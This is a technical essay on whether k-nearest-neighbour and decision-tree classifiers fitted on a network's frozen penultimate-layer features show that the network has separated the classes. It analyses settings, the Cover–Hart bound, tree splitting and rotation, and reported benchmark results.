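# Comparing a neural network with k-nearest-neighbour and decision-tree classifiers fitted on its penultimate-layer features

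## The comparison and the argument drawn from it

In a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, many layers turn the input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, and one last layer turns that list into a score for each class. The last layer is simple enough that a researcher can replace it with another simple classifier. Two common replacements are the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN), which gives a new case the most common label among the stored cases most similar to it, and the decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no tests.

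The replacement classifier is often about as accurate as the network. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, trained a deep network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.22% of unseen test images correctly, and k-NN labelled 95.25% correctly using the numbers that reach the network's last layer. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network scored 78.99% and k-NN 78.97%. Each benchmark has ten thousand test images, so the number labelled correctly differed by three on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100.

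Researchers commonly infer from an equal score that the network does the hard part of the task before its last layer, since a method as crude as k-nearest neighbours or a decision tree can do the rest. This is partly right, but the equal score supports it less than one would expect.

### Cutting the network in two

The notation comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, with one letter added for the last layer. Write the network as

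f(x) = g(h(x)).

Here x is the input and h stands for every layer except the last. The output h(x) is a vector of p numbers, the penultimate-layer features. (Papers also call it the last-layer features, the last hidden layer or the embedding.) The remaining piece, g, is the head. It is linear: it multiplies the features by a table of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and so produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score,

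predicted class = the c that maximises w_c · h(x) + b_c,

where w_c is the row of W that belongs to class c. Many networks then pass the scores through a softmax, a function that converts them to probabilities, but this never changes which class comes out on top.

In the network that Cohen and colleagues used, p is 640. The network converts the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR photograph into 640 features, which are the input to the head. For ten classes, the head has ten rows of 640 weights. Training determines what each feature represents by adjusting the weights inside h, together with W and b, until the network's scores fit a set of labelled examples called the training set. A classifier's test accuracy is the share of examples it classifies correctly in the test set, a separate set of labelled examples that is not used in training.

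### The procedure

Notley and Magdon-Ismail (2018), in *Examining the Use of Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, set out the comparison in a form that later work has largely kept:

1. Train the whole network on the training set.
2. Remove the head and freeze the rest, so that no weight inside h changes from here on.
3. Run labelled training examples through h and store each feature vector with its label.
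4. Fit the new classifier, the readout, on these stored vectors.
5. Run the test examples through the same frozen h, and score the readout and the full network on them.

Freezing matters because the readout is meant to measure features the network already has. If the weights in h could change while the readout was being fitted, a good score might reflect features produced by that fitting. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fit a linear classifier at every layer and compare these classifiers to thermometers, because they have adjustable parameters of their own but leave the network unchanged.

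For k-NN, the stored vectors form a feature bank. Given a new vector h(x), the method measures its distance to every vector in the bank, takes the k closest, and outputs the label that most of them carry. Fitting consists of storage and nothing else, although somebody still has to choose k and the kind of distance. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite imagery, picks k from 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 by accuracy on validation data, a third portion of labelled examples kept for such choices, and picks the distance in the same way. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) builds the bank from 80% of the labelled training data and uses the other 20% for validation, so that no choice depends on the test labels. (Whether the bank may contain the very examples that shaped h is a question about overfitting.)

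A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to h(x) until it reaches a leaf, and each leaf has one class label. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) distinguishes axis-aligned trees, in which each test compares a single feature with a threshold, from oblique trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Fitting the tree means using the labelled vectors to choose the tests and their order.

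### The argument

Put as premises, the usual reasoning runs as follows.

- The readout cannot learn new features; it has to use the ones it receives.
- The same kind of readout does poorly on raw inputs.
- On h(x), it does as well as the whole network.
- Therefore h has already done the work of separating the classes.

Recent papers that use k-NN to evaluate features rely on the claim that it learns no features of its own. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) uses it to evaluate features without optimising the parameters of an additional classifier, and *Deep Learning for Taxol Exposure Analysis* (2025) gives nearly the same reason. By contrast, *TRIPROBE* (2026) adds a small multilayer perceptron after an encoder and judges separability from the vectors that enter the perceptron's final layer. A perceptron with a hidden layer can build new features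 from the encoder's output, so if the classes are well separated in those vectors, some of the separation may come from the perceptron rather than the encoder.

Although k-NN cannot learn features, it is a flexible classifier. With k = 1, it returns the correct label for every vector in its bank, however the labels are scattered, as long as no two identical vectors have different labels. Its decision boundaries can follow the shape of the data. But it cannot change the distance measure to give useful features more weight or useless ones less.

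Trees fit the premise less well. A tree selects some features and ignores the rest, and a deep one can divide the space into very complicated regions. Ensembles of trees are more flexible still. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) uses k-NN alongside XGBoost, which fits 300 trees there and can reweight, combine and discard features. A tree's accuracy therefore means little for this argument unless its size is known, since the credit belongs to h when the tree has only a few splits but may not when it has a thousand.

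The premise about raw inputs is needed to rule out an easy task. If k-NN did just as well on pixels, we could learn nothing about h from its success on h(x). Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that ordinary distance between raw images is a poor guide to their class. The premise does not hold for every dataset. On a set of object silhouettes, Notley and Magdon-Ismail found that k-NN did about as well on the pixels as on the features, and better than the network in both cases. k-NN on the features also does not always match the network. In the same study, it did slightly worse than the network on handwritten digits and better on recordings of epileptic seizures.

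In the conclusion, the "work" that h does is to change the format of the information about the class until a simple rule can use it, and the whole argument concerns that format. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information about the class. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does. Whatever h(x) reveals about the class was therefore already in x. Their example compares a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to escape the lion.

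Cohen and colleagues draw two conclusions from their results. The first, about h, is that training builds a distance under which k-NN generalises well. The second, about g, is that the network classifies new images much as k-NN would. Equal accuracy bears on the first conclusion but supports the second only weakly, since two classifiers can both get 95% right and fail on different images.

### The head is already a simple readout

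The argument has a problem: the part of the network it replaces, g, was already simple. It is a linear classifier, which Alain and Bengio describe as "the most elementary form of useful classifier". If the network scores 95.22% on the test set, then at least one linear rule on h(x), the one given by W and b, also scores 95.22%. This follows from the architecture and the network's accuracy, without fitting a nearest-neighbour classifier or a tree.

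If k-NN had scored only 60% on the same features, that would not show that h had failed to separate the classes, because the head would still be separating them with 95% accuracy. The k-NN score therefore cannot establish whether h separates the classes, which is what the argument uses it for. A new linear classifier trained at this point in the network would be even less informative. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that in ResNet152, a deep image network, a linear classifier must have the same accuracy on the last pooled features as on the output scores.

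The objection depends on where the network is split. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, also split a network into a feature part and a classifier part, but they split VGG16, an older image network, after its last convolutional layer. Two hidden layers and the linear output layer come after that point, so the network's accuracy does not show that a linear rule could classify images from the features there. Testing a linear readout therefore provided new information. It misclassified 8.04% of test images, compared with 6.79% for the network.

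It also depends on the network having a trained classification head. Many current networks learn their features without labels, so their only accuracy figure comes from a classifier fitted on those features. The cuneiform study compares two such networks on 218 signs. With k = 10, k-NN reaches 16.29% accuracy on the features of a network trained on cuneiform and 7.79% on those of one trained on everyday photographs. Both scores are low, but the comparison is more informative than it would be if each network had a trained head for the same signs.

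For an ordinary classifier cut just below its head, parity can still add evidence for a claim more specific than "the classes are separable". k-NN tests whether examples of one class lie near each other, which linear separation does not imply. For example, if one of 640 features is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the other 639 vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the class, a head that uses only the informative feature makes no mistakes. But the squared distance between two animals averages about 1,280, and it is only 4 greater on average for a cat and a dog than for two cats, while the random features shift it by about 70 in either direction. The nearest neighbour's label therefore predicts the class little better than chance.

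Such gaps occur in practice. Interatomic potentials are networks that predict the energies and forces in a collection of atoms, and *Out-of-training properties* examines what else can be predicted from their frozen features. On features from one of these networks, UMA, XGBoost scored 0.817 at predicting a material's crystal system, while k-NN scored 0.583. The features clearly contained the information, but much of it was not reflected in which materials were near neighbours.

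An axis-aligned tree tests whether a few single features are enough to tell the classes apart. In the example with cats and dogs, it needs only one split, using the same features on which k-NN fails. Rotating the feature space so that every new feature mixes all the old ones changes no distances, so k-NN makes the same predictions as before. The head can too, if its weights are suitably altered. But the tree can no longer separate the classes with one split, because no single feature carries the class. A small, accurate tree is therefore rather surprising. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, found one in a network for handwritten digits. They recorded only whether each unit in the last hidden layer was on or off. A tree with nine splits, the fewest that can lead to ten different classes, classified 97.81% of test digits correctly, in line with the network.

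Even these narrower readings depend on the absolute score as well as the gap. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) compares a linear readout with a rule that picks the class whose average feature vector is closest. Their accuracies are 80.1% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10, and 47.6% and 45.9% on CIFAR-100. The paper concludes from the small gaps that the class clusters are compact and well separated. That seems too strong for CIFAR-100, where both readouts get more than half the images wrong, because two readouts can have similar accuracy even when the classes overlap badly.

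Parity with k-NN is interesting because nothing in the set-up requires it. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, notes that the last layer could in principle be a nearest-neighbour classifier, and that the penultimate features should then have different properties. Standard training uses a linear head and a loss that depends only on the class scores, with no term that measures the distance between two examples of the same class.

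## How a k-nearest-neighbour classifier reads the features

The network's head multiplies features by weights and does not compare examples. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights and predicts from the distances between a new feature vector and the stored ones. Its accuracy therefore depends on properties of the features that do not affect the head, and on several settings that the head lacks.

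### The algorithm and its settings

k-NN lets the k stored vectors closest to a new one vote on its class, so a researcher has to choose k, a distance and a way of counting the votes. Write q = h(x) for the features of a new input and u₁, …, uₙ for the labelled vectors in the feature bank.

The usual distances between q and a stored vector u, each with p features, are

L1: d = |q₁ − u₁| + … + |qₚ − uₚ|

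L2: d = √((q₁ − u₁)² + … + (qₚ − uₚ)²)

cosine: d = 1 − (q · u) / (‖q‖ ‖u‖)

where ‖q‖ is the length of q. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. Because it squares the differences, a large difference in one feature can outweigh small differences in many others, and L1 reduces this effect. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors.

In a plain vote, each neighbour counts once. In a weighted vote, closer neighbours count for more. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, turn weighted votes into class probabilities:

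p(c | q) = (sum of exp(−d(q, uᵢ)/τ) over the neighbours of class c) / (the same sum over all k neighbours).

The temperature τ sets how fast a neighbour's weight falls with distance. Suppose k is 3, the nearest neighbour is a cat with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the query, and the other two are dogs with a similarity of 0.80. A plain vote gives "dog". If each vote has weight exp(similarity/τ) and τ is 0.1, the cat counts about 4.5 times as much as each dog, and the answer is "cat". At τ = 1 the weights are nearly equal, and the answer is "dog" again.

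On photographs of 200 bird species, Jia and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the temperature τ increased to 0.1 and could fall beyond that. At τ = 0.01, the prediction depended too heavily on the most similar images. A larger k did not always help, because more distant neighbours are more likely to have the wrong label. This mattered less at low temperatures, where distant neighbours have little weight.

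Researchers choose these settings in different ways, which affects how fair the comparison with the head is. Notley and Magdon-Ismail use validation data to pick k from 3, 5, 7, 11, 25 and the square root of the number of training examples. Their comparison is still uneven, because they trained the standalone network on the training and validation data together, but trained the network that supplied features to k-NN on the training data alone. For the object silhouettes, the standalone network had 6,407 training images and the feature network had 4,100. Weaker features may be part of the reason k-NN scored slightly below the network on some datasets, such as handwritten digits.

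Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Swingers*, search a grid of values for k and τ and keep the pair that scores best on the same images they use to report accuracy. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses a plain vote and reports the better result of k = 10 and k = 20. Choosing settings this way is reasonable for ranking networks that all get the same treatment, but it makes k-NN look slightly too good when compared with a head that has no settings left to choose.

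Some papers also report a nearest-neighbour score that is easy to confuse with accuracy. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* uses a weighted vote with k = 50 and τ = 0.1, but its main measure is recall at k, the share of queries with at least one neighbour of the right class among the nearest k. Recall at k = 1 equals k-NN accuracy, but at k = 50 a query counts as a success even if 49 neighbours have the wrong label, so recall at 50 is not comparable with the network's accuracy.

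The decision boundary of k-NN consists of many flat pieces. For two classes, *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) builds it from comparisons of the form

zᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ) · (q − (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2),

where uᵢ belongs to one class and uⱼ to the other. This is the squared L2 distance from q to uⱼ minus the squared distance from q to uᵢ, so it is positive when q is closer to uᵢ. Each comparison is linear in q, like the head's. But the head has only one comparison for each pair of classes, while k-NN with 500 stored examples per class has 250,000. The weights in each comparison are simply the differences between two stored vectors, which is why k-NN cannot ignore a useless feature.

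### Scaling, pooling and PCA

If one feature grows tenfold throughout the data, a head can produce the same scores by dividing that feature's weight by ten. k-NN has no weight to adjust, so the feature contributes a hundred times as much to the squared L2 distance. Researchers therefore often rescale the features first. Fuller and colleagues standardise them, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that all features have the same spread. *Automatic Recognition of Abdominal Organs in Ultrasound Images* (Li, Xu and Meng, 2021) uses the minimum and maximum to rescale the values to between 0 and 1.

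L2-normalisation divides each feature vector by its length. For two vectors of length 1, the squared L2 distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so L2 and cosine distance select the same neighbours. Jia and colleagues, who normalise their features, got 63.67% on the bird photographs with squared L2 distance and 63.33% with cosine similarity, at slightly different temperatures. Normalisation discards the vector's length, but a head without constants b would still rank the classes the same way, since doubling q doubles every class score.

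Pooling can matter much more. A convolutional network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and pooling reduces the grid to a single vector. When Jia and colleagues tested k-NN on features from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it scored 63.67% with the maximum of each feature over the grid, 55.07% with the average, and 47.96% with the whole grid kept as one long vector. ResNet-50's own head receives the average. The best k-NN score therefore comes from a vector that the head does not use, so it is not strictly a result about penultimate-layer features.

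With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, k-NN can similarly use either one summary vector or the average over the patches. Fuller and colleagues compute both and report the better one for each dataset. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes, k-NN with features from SimDINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, reached 78.1% accuracy using the summary vector and 63.8% using the average.

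Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums that keep as much of the variance as possible. When Cohen and colleagues used it to reduce their 640 features to 64, k-NN accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.05 points, so the discarded directions had hardly affected the vote. But PCA does not use the labels, so it can also discard the direction that separates the classes.

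### Two cases where k-NN and a linear head disagree

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, 639 irrelevant features caused errors in k-NN but not in the head. Fewer features are enough to cause these errors if they vary more. For example, if one feature is still +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and 100 others are random noise with a standard deviation of 10, k-NN makes errors but the head is still always right.

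For k-NN, the noise contributes about 20,000 to the squared L2 distance between two animals, give or take 2,800, while a difference in class contributes 4. With 10,000 stored examples, the nearest neighbour has the right label about 50.2% of the time, and a vote among 30 neighbours is hardly more accurate.

Preprocessing changes this result. Standardisation gives the noise features the same spread as the class feature. The nearest neighbour is then right about 70% of the time, and a vote among the 30 nearest is right about 95% of the time. PCA on the original features instead drops the class feature first, because its variance is 1 and each noise feature's variance is 100. Li and colleagues keep enough components to account for 99% of the variance, which here would remove the class feature and keep all the noise features.

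In the second case, k-NN succeeds and the head fails. Suppose there are two features. Half the cats are close to (1, 1) and half are close to (−1, −1), while half the dogs are close to (1, −1) and half are close to (−1, 1). This is called an XOR pattern because the class depends on whether the two signs match. Each animal's nearest neighbours are in its own cluster, so k-NN is always right as long as k is smaller than the number of animals in each cluster.

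A linear head would need a function s(q) = w · q + b that is positive for cats and negative for dogs. Its values at the two cat centres add up to 2b, and so do its values at the two dog centres, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A linear head can at best classify three of the four clusters correctly, which is 75% if they are equal in size.

The features behind an accurate head can still look like the first case, because the head only needs some direction that separates the classes, and the features can vary by any amount in other directions. They cannot look like the second case, because no head could reach 95% accuracy on the four XOR clusters alone. An XOR pattern may still appear in two of the features if others separate the classes, or among the few examples that the head gets wrong. k-NN can therefore be much less accurate than a head with 95% accuracy,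 but at most five points more accurate.

Networks trained without labels have no classification head, so k-NN and a linear classifier can rank them differently. Fuller and colleagues compare a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images, with their own variant, Half-Swingers. After 800 passes through the training images, Half-Swingers was 4.2 points ahead on ImageNet with k-NN but 1.1 points behind with a linear classifier.

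### The Cover–Hart bound

Cohen and colleagues connect their results to an inequality that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967:

E* ≤ E ≤ E*(2 − ME*/(M − 1)).

Here M is the number of classes and E is the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1. E* is the Bayes error rate, the lowest that any classifier could reach using these features. It is above zero when examples of different classes can have identical feature values.

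At a given point in feature space, class c has probability p_c. If the bank is unlimited, the nearest neighbour lies practically at the same point, and its label is an independent draw from the same probabilities. The two labels match with probability Σp_c², so the nearest-neighbour rule errs with probability 1 − Σp_c². The best possible rule picks the most likely class and errs with probability r = 1 − max p_c. For a given r, the nearest-neighbour rule's error is highest when the other M − 1 classes are equally likely, and it then equals 2r − Mr²/(M − 1). This expression is concave in r, so the upper bound on the rule's average error over all points is the expression's value at E*, the average of r.

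For ten classes and E* = 5%, the bracket is 2 − 10 × 0.05/9 ≈ 1.944, and the upper bound is about 9.7%. The nearest-neighbour rule errs between 5% and 9.7% of the time. It reaches the upper figure if the most likely class has a 95% probability everywhere and the other nine share the rest equally. The error rate is 5% if, for example, only one class is possible for 90% of examples and two are equally likely for the other 10%, where the best rule and the nearest neighbour both err half the time. Even under ideal conditions, then, the theory allows a gap of almost five points and does not guarantee parity.

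The bound mainly assumes that the bank is unlimited and that the stored examples and queries are independent draws from one distribution. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removes Cover and Hart's further conditions on that distribution for the two-class case, but still assumes independent draws.

The noisy cats and dogs example shows how much the first premise matters. One feature determines the class exactly, so E* is zero, and E would also be zero with an unlimited bank. With 10,000 stored vectors, E is nearly 50%, and reducing it to 5% would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ vectors. Drakopoulos's *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* derives an upper bound for a finite bank, with an extra term that depends on the particular bank and on how smoothly the class likelihoods vary.

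The bound gives little support to Cohen and colleagues' suggestion, based on their results, that deep networks can reach the Bayes error rate. Their nearest-neighbour error on CIFAR-10 was 4.76% at k = 1, so even if both premises held, E* could be anywhere from 2.4% to 4.76%. E* would also be the lowest possible error from h(x) alone, and the lowest possible error from the photographs may be smaller. The second premise does not hold, because the bank consists of the images h was trained on.

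### Measured accuracy

The network in the CIFAR experiments of Cohen and colleagues is a Wide-ResNet, a deep convolutional network. They varied k and the distance, and averaged accuracy over ten runs:

| k | CIFAR-10, L1 | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-100, L1 | CIFAR-100, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.24% | 95.23% | 78.91% | 78.91% |
| 5 | 95.26% | 95.25% | 79.00% | 78.99% |
| 30 | 95.25% | 95.23% | 78.97% | 78.98% |
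| 150 | 95.25% | 95.21% | 78.97% | 78.98% |
| 1,000 | 95.24% | 95.22% | 76.58% | 74.66% |
| Network | 95.22% | 95.22% | 78.99% | 78.99% |

The settings make no practical difference in most of the table. On CIFAR-10, one neighbour and a thousand neighbours give the same accuracy, which suggests that most test images lie deep inside a region where one class dominates. The exception is k = 1,000 on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, so at least half of the thousand votes must come from wrong classes. If most of those votes go to one neighbouring class, that class can nearly tie with the right one.

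The neural network and k-NN differed more in accuracy when the network was small, with only two layers. Cohen and colleagues report gaps of 4.44 percentage points on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and 4.52 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST gap is hard to reconcile with their finding that k-NN correctly classified about 99.7% of the digits the network got right, which means k-NN could be at most about 0.3 points less accurate than the network.

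In all their networks, Cohen and colleagues added a layer just before the head to L2-normalise the features, which may have helped k-NN. They did this because earlier work had found that it makes the classes cluster better. The head and k-NN both receive vectors of length 1, and the network has learned its features under that constraint. The close match in the table may not carry over to networks without such a layer.

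The results of Jia and colleagues on ImageNet are more mixed. They compared k-NN with linear classifiers on the frozen features of networks trained with labels:

| Network | Linear classifier | k-NN | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 72.65% | −3.36 |
| Swin-T | 80.98% | 80.06% | −0.92 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.20% | 80.25% | +1.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.70% | 77.27% | +1.57 |

The last three are transformers. Even the smallest of these differences amounts to 460 of the 50,000 test images, so k-NN did not strictly match the linear classifier on any of the four networks. Pooling also affects the ResNet-50 figure, since k-NN used the maximum over the grid. Still, k-NN came closer to the linear classifier on features learned with labels than on features learned without them. For four ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, it was 5.0 to 6.1 points behind.

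In the ultrasound study, k-NN did at least as well as the head for all six networks that Li and colleagues tested. They had 300 training images of six organs and only 60 test images, so one test image changes accuracy by 1.67 percentage points. They tried five values of k and four distances for each network, and since they describe no validation set, they probably chose k on the test images. Under these conditions, the margins of one or two images on three of the networks mean little. k-NN won by seven and nine images on two other networks, but their heads used the features poorly, scoring only 80% and 73.33%, so k-NN had room to improve on them.

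More recently, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared three such models on 49 datasets. A tabular foundation model receives a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. The three models have almost the same accuracy, but k-NN with k = 5 gives very different results on their frozen features. It scores 85.6% on TabICLv2's features, against 86.4% for the model itself. For Mitra it scores 78.9% against 86.0%, and for TabPFNv2 54.7% against 85.4%.

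On TabICLv2, as on CIFAR, the settings hardly affect accuracy. It stays between 85.5% and 85.8% from k = 1 to k = 10, with L2 or cosine distance. The exception is Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the feature space by its covariance and lowers accuracy to 65–70%. Biloš and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance from few rows.

The low score on TabPFNv2 may come partly from violating an assumption of the Cover–Hart bound, that labelled rows and test queries come from the same distribution. *TabOmics* (2026), which presents another model of this kind, points out that a labelled row's features contain that row's own label, while a test row's features cannot. The two sets of features therefore have different distributions. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) avoids this by dividing the labelled rows into folds and computing each fold's features as if its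 labels were unknown, with the other folds as labelled context. Features extracted this way are nearly separable by class. Biloš and colleagues instead fit their classifiers directly on the labelled rows.

The labels cannot be a general explanation, since TabICLv2 also receives them and k-NN works well on its features. Biloš and colleagues offer a different explanation. They find that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it took a weighted vote among the labelled rows, with weights from one of its late attention layers. Such a vote by itself scores 80.4%. It resembles k-NN with a learned similarity instead of a fixed distance, and it can work even if the final features don't place rows of the same class close together. Running k-NN on features computed fold by fold would show how much of the 31-point gap is due to the labels.

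## How a decision tree reads the same features

Unlike k-NN, a decision tree can ignore useless features, because a feature that appears in no test has no effect on the prediction. But an axis-aligned tree can test only one feature at a time, so its accuracy depends on how well individual features predict the class. The accuracy of k-NN depends on this much less, and that of the network's head doesn't depend on it at all.

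### Growing a tree

Most software grows trees greedily. It picks the best first test, then the best next test within each resulting group, and never revises an earlier choice. The best-known algorithm is CART, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the stored feature vectors in one group.

1. Sort the group by each feature in turn, and place a candidate threshold halfway between every two neighbouring values.
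2. For each candidate, divide the group into the vectors below the threshold and those above it, and measure how mixed the classes are in each part.
3. Keep the feature and threshold that leave the least mixture.
4. Treat each part as a new group and start again, until a stopping rule applies. A group that stays undivided becomes a leaf, which predicts its most common label.

There are two usual measures of mixture. If p_c is the share of class c in a group, then

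Gini impurity = 1 − Σp_c²

entropy = −Σp_c log₂ p_c.

Gini impurity and entropy are both zero when the group has only one class. Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels, which is why the same expression gave the nearest neighbour's error in the Cover–Hart argument. A split's score is the impurity of the group minus the size-weighted average impurity of its two parts. With entropy, this score is called the information gain.

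For example, take four photographs of cats and six of dogs. Sorted by some feature, they run cat, cat, cat, dog, cat, and then five dogs. The group has a Gini impurity of 0.48 and an entropy of 0.971. Three of the nine possible thresholds give:

| Threshold | Below | Above | Average Gini impurity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the 3rd photograph | 3 cats | 1 cat, 6 dogs | 0.171 | 0.557 |
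| After the 4th | 3 cats, 1 dog | 1 cat, 5 dogs | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| After the 5th | 4 cats, 1 dog | 5 dogs | 0.160 | 0.610 |

The threshold after the fifth photograph scores best on both measures. The five dogs above it form a leaf, and the algorithm searches for another test, probably on a different feature, to separate the remaining dog from the four cats. With 512 features and 50,000 training images, the first split alone has up to 25.6 million candidates.

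CART chooses splits to minimise average impurity rather than the number of errors. Suppose a group has 400 cats and 400 dogs. One split produces a part with 300 cats and 100 dogs and a part with 100 cats and 300 dogs. Another produces a part with 200 cats and 400 dogs and a part with only 200 cats. If each part predicts its majority class, both splits get 200 animals wrong. CART chooses the second, which has an average impurity of 0.333 against 0.375, because one part contains only cats and needs no more splits.

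Greedy growing can also miss a good tree. In the XOR pattern, where the class depends on whether two features have the same sign, three splits classify every animal correctly. But no first split reduces the impurity, since any threshold on either feature leaves equal shares of cats and dogs on both sides. In a real sample, the algorithm therefore chooses its first split based on chance differences in those shares.

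Without a stopping rule, the algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf has a single class. This is possible on almost any training set, but it causes overfitting. Common rules limit the depth or require a minimum number of examples in each leaf. Pruning starts from a large tree and removes splits that contribute little. CART does this by minimising the error plus a penalty α for each leaf, and α can be chosen using validation data. Mouton and Davel set no depth limit and did no pruning, so their tree for handwritten digits kept splitting until each leaf had a single class, which took nine splits.

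### Splits on weighted sums

An oblique tree replaces the test on one feature with a test of the form w · h(x) ≥ t. An axis-aligned tree is an oblique tree with a single non-zero weight in each split. Good oblique splits are harder to find, because an algorithm can try every threshold that matters for one feature, but with 512 features there are far too many possible weighted sums to try.

One solution that takes little computation is to try a random selection of feature sums. NeuroData's *Supervised Decision Trees*, a software guide, describes such a method, in which the user sets how many features each sum may combine. Like that method, the 1990s algorithm OC1 grows the tree greedily, but it adjusts the weights of a split one at a time and adds random jumps to escape poor solutions.

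Hada and colleagues use a different method, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO). It starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights, and improves the nodes in repeated passes from the bottom up. At each split, TAO works out which branch would give the better prediction for each training example if the rest of the tree stayed the same. It then fits a linear classifier to send each example to its better branch. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero, which makes the splits sparse. If all the weights in a split become zero, every example takes the same branch, and TAO removes the split.

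An oblique tree can match the head exactly if it is large enough. The head picks the class with the highest score, and a tree can find that class by comparing the scores of classes 1 and 2, then comparing the higher score with class 3's, and so on. Each comparison is linear in h(x), and the first has weights w₁ − w₂. For ten classes, every path has nine comparisons and the whole tree has 511 splits. So when an oblique tree is much less accurate than the head, the cause must be the tree's size or how it was fitted, since the head reaches its accuracy with the same features.

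### Rotation

For an axis-aligned tree, the features themselves can be the obstacle, even when the classes are easy to separate. This is why a rotation could ruin the one-split tree for cats and dogs without affecting k-NN or the head. If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity, and for any two vectors q and u

‖Rq − Ru‖² = (q − u)ᵀRᵀR(q − u) = ‖q − u‖².

Rotating the features by an orthogonal matrix R preserves all L2 distances, although it generally changes L1 distances. The network's linear head gives the same outputs if WRᵀ replaces its weight matrix W. An axis-aligned tree, however, has to split on the individual rotated coordinates.

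How much a tree can lose by splitting on one feature at a time depends on how widely the class information is spread across the features. Suppose two equally common classes have means that differ by δ in each of p features, and every feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratio on a single feature is δ/σ. If we instead sum all the features and divide by √p, the means differ by pδ/√p = √p · δ. The noise in the sum has variance pσ², so after the division its standard deviation is σ. The ratio is therefore √p · δ/σ, which is the highest possible along any direction. With p = 512, this is about 23 times the ratio on a single feature.

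If δ is set so that a threshold on the best direction is right 99% of the time, a threshold on one feature is right 54% of the time. Accuracy improves very slowly as the tree gets deeper. A tree with ten tests on every path has 1,023 splits but cannot exceed 63% accuracy, because ten features together do not contain enough evidence. Reaching 95% would require some paths to test about 256 different features. No ordinary training set could support paths that long, since halving 50,000 examples sixteen times leaves less than one per leaf.

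k-NN copes much better here because small differences in many features add up in the distance. With 10,000 stored examples, the nearest neighbour is right roughly 80% of the time, and a vote among 30 neighbours is right more than 95% of the time. If we then rotate the space so that the best direction becomes the first feature, k-NN's accuracy stays exactly the same, while a tree with one split goes from 54% to 99%.

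The axis-aligned tree is a stricter test than k-NN in that it needs the classes to be separable along individual features, while k-NN only needs examples of the same class to be close together. But it isn't stricter in every case, since a single split succeeds in the earlier example with cats and dogs, where k-NN fails.

Information about a class seems to be more concentrated in small groups of trained features than it would be in arbitrary coordinates. Hada and colleagues rotated the features of VGG16 and fitted TAO trees again. With no penalty on the weights, the test error stayed the same, as expected, because oblique splits can adjust their weights to compensate for a rotation. With a penalty that forced each split to use few features, the error rose to 11.3%, compared with 7.90% for the sparse tree they had chosen on the original features.

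### From ten classes to two hundred

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) fitted two kinds of tree on the frozen features of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 512 penultimate-layer features. One had axis-aligned splits chosen by information gain, and the other was an oblique tree built with OC1. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The last row of the table shows a third tree, which they built directly from the head's weights.

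| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Information-gain tree | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| OC1 oblique tree | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |
| Tree from the head's weights | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |

With ten classes, all three trees come within about one percentage point of the network. With a hundred, the best tree is 11.5 points behind, and with two hundred it is 12 points behind. A reader who saw only the CIFAR-10 column would therefore overestimate how easily a tree can use ResNet-18's features.

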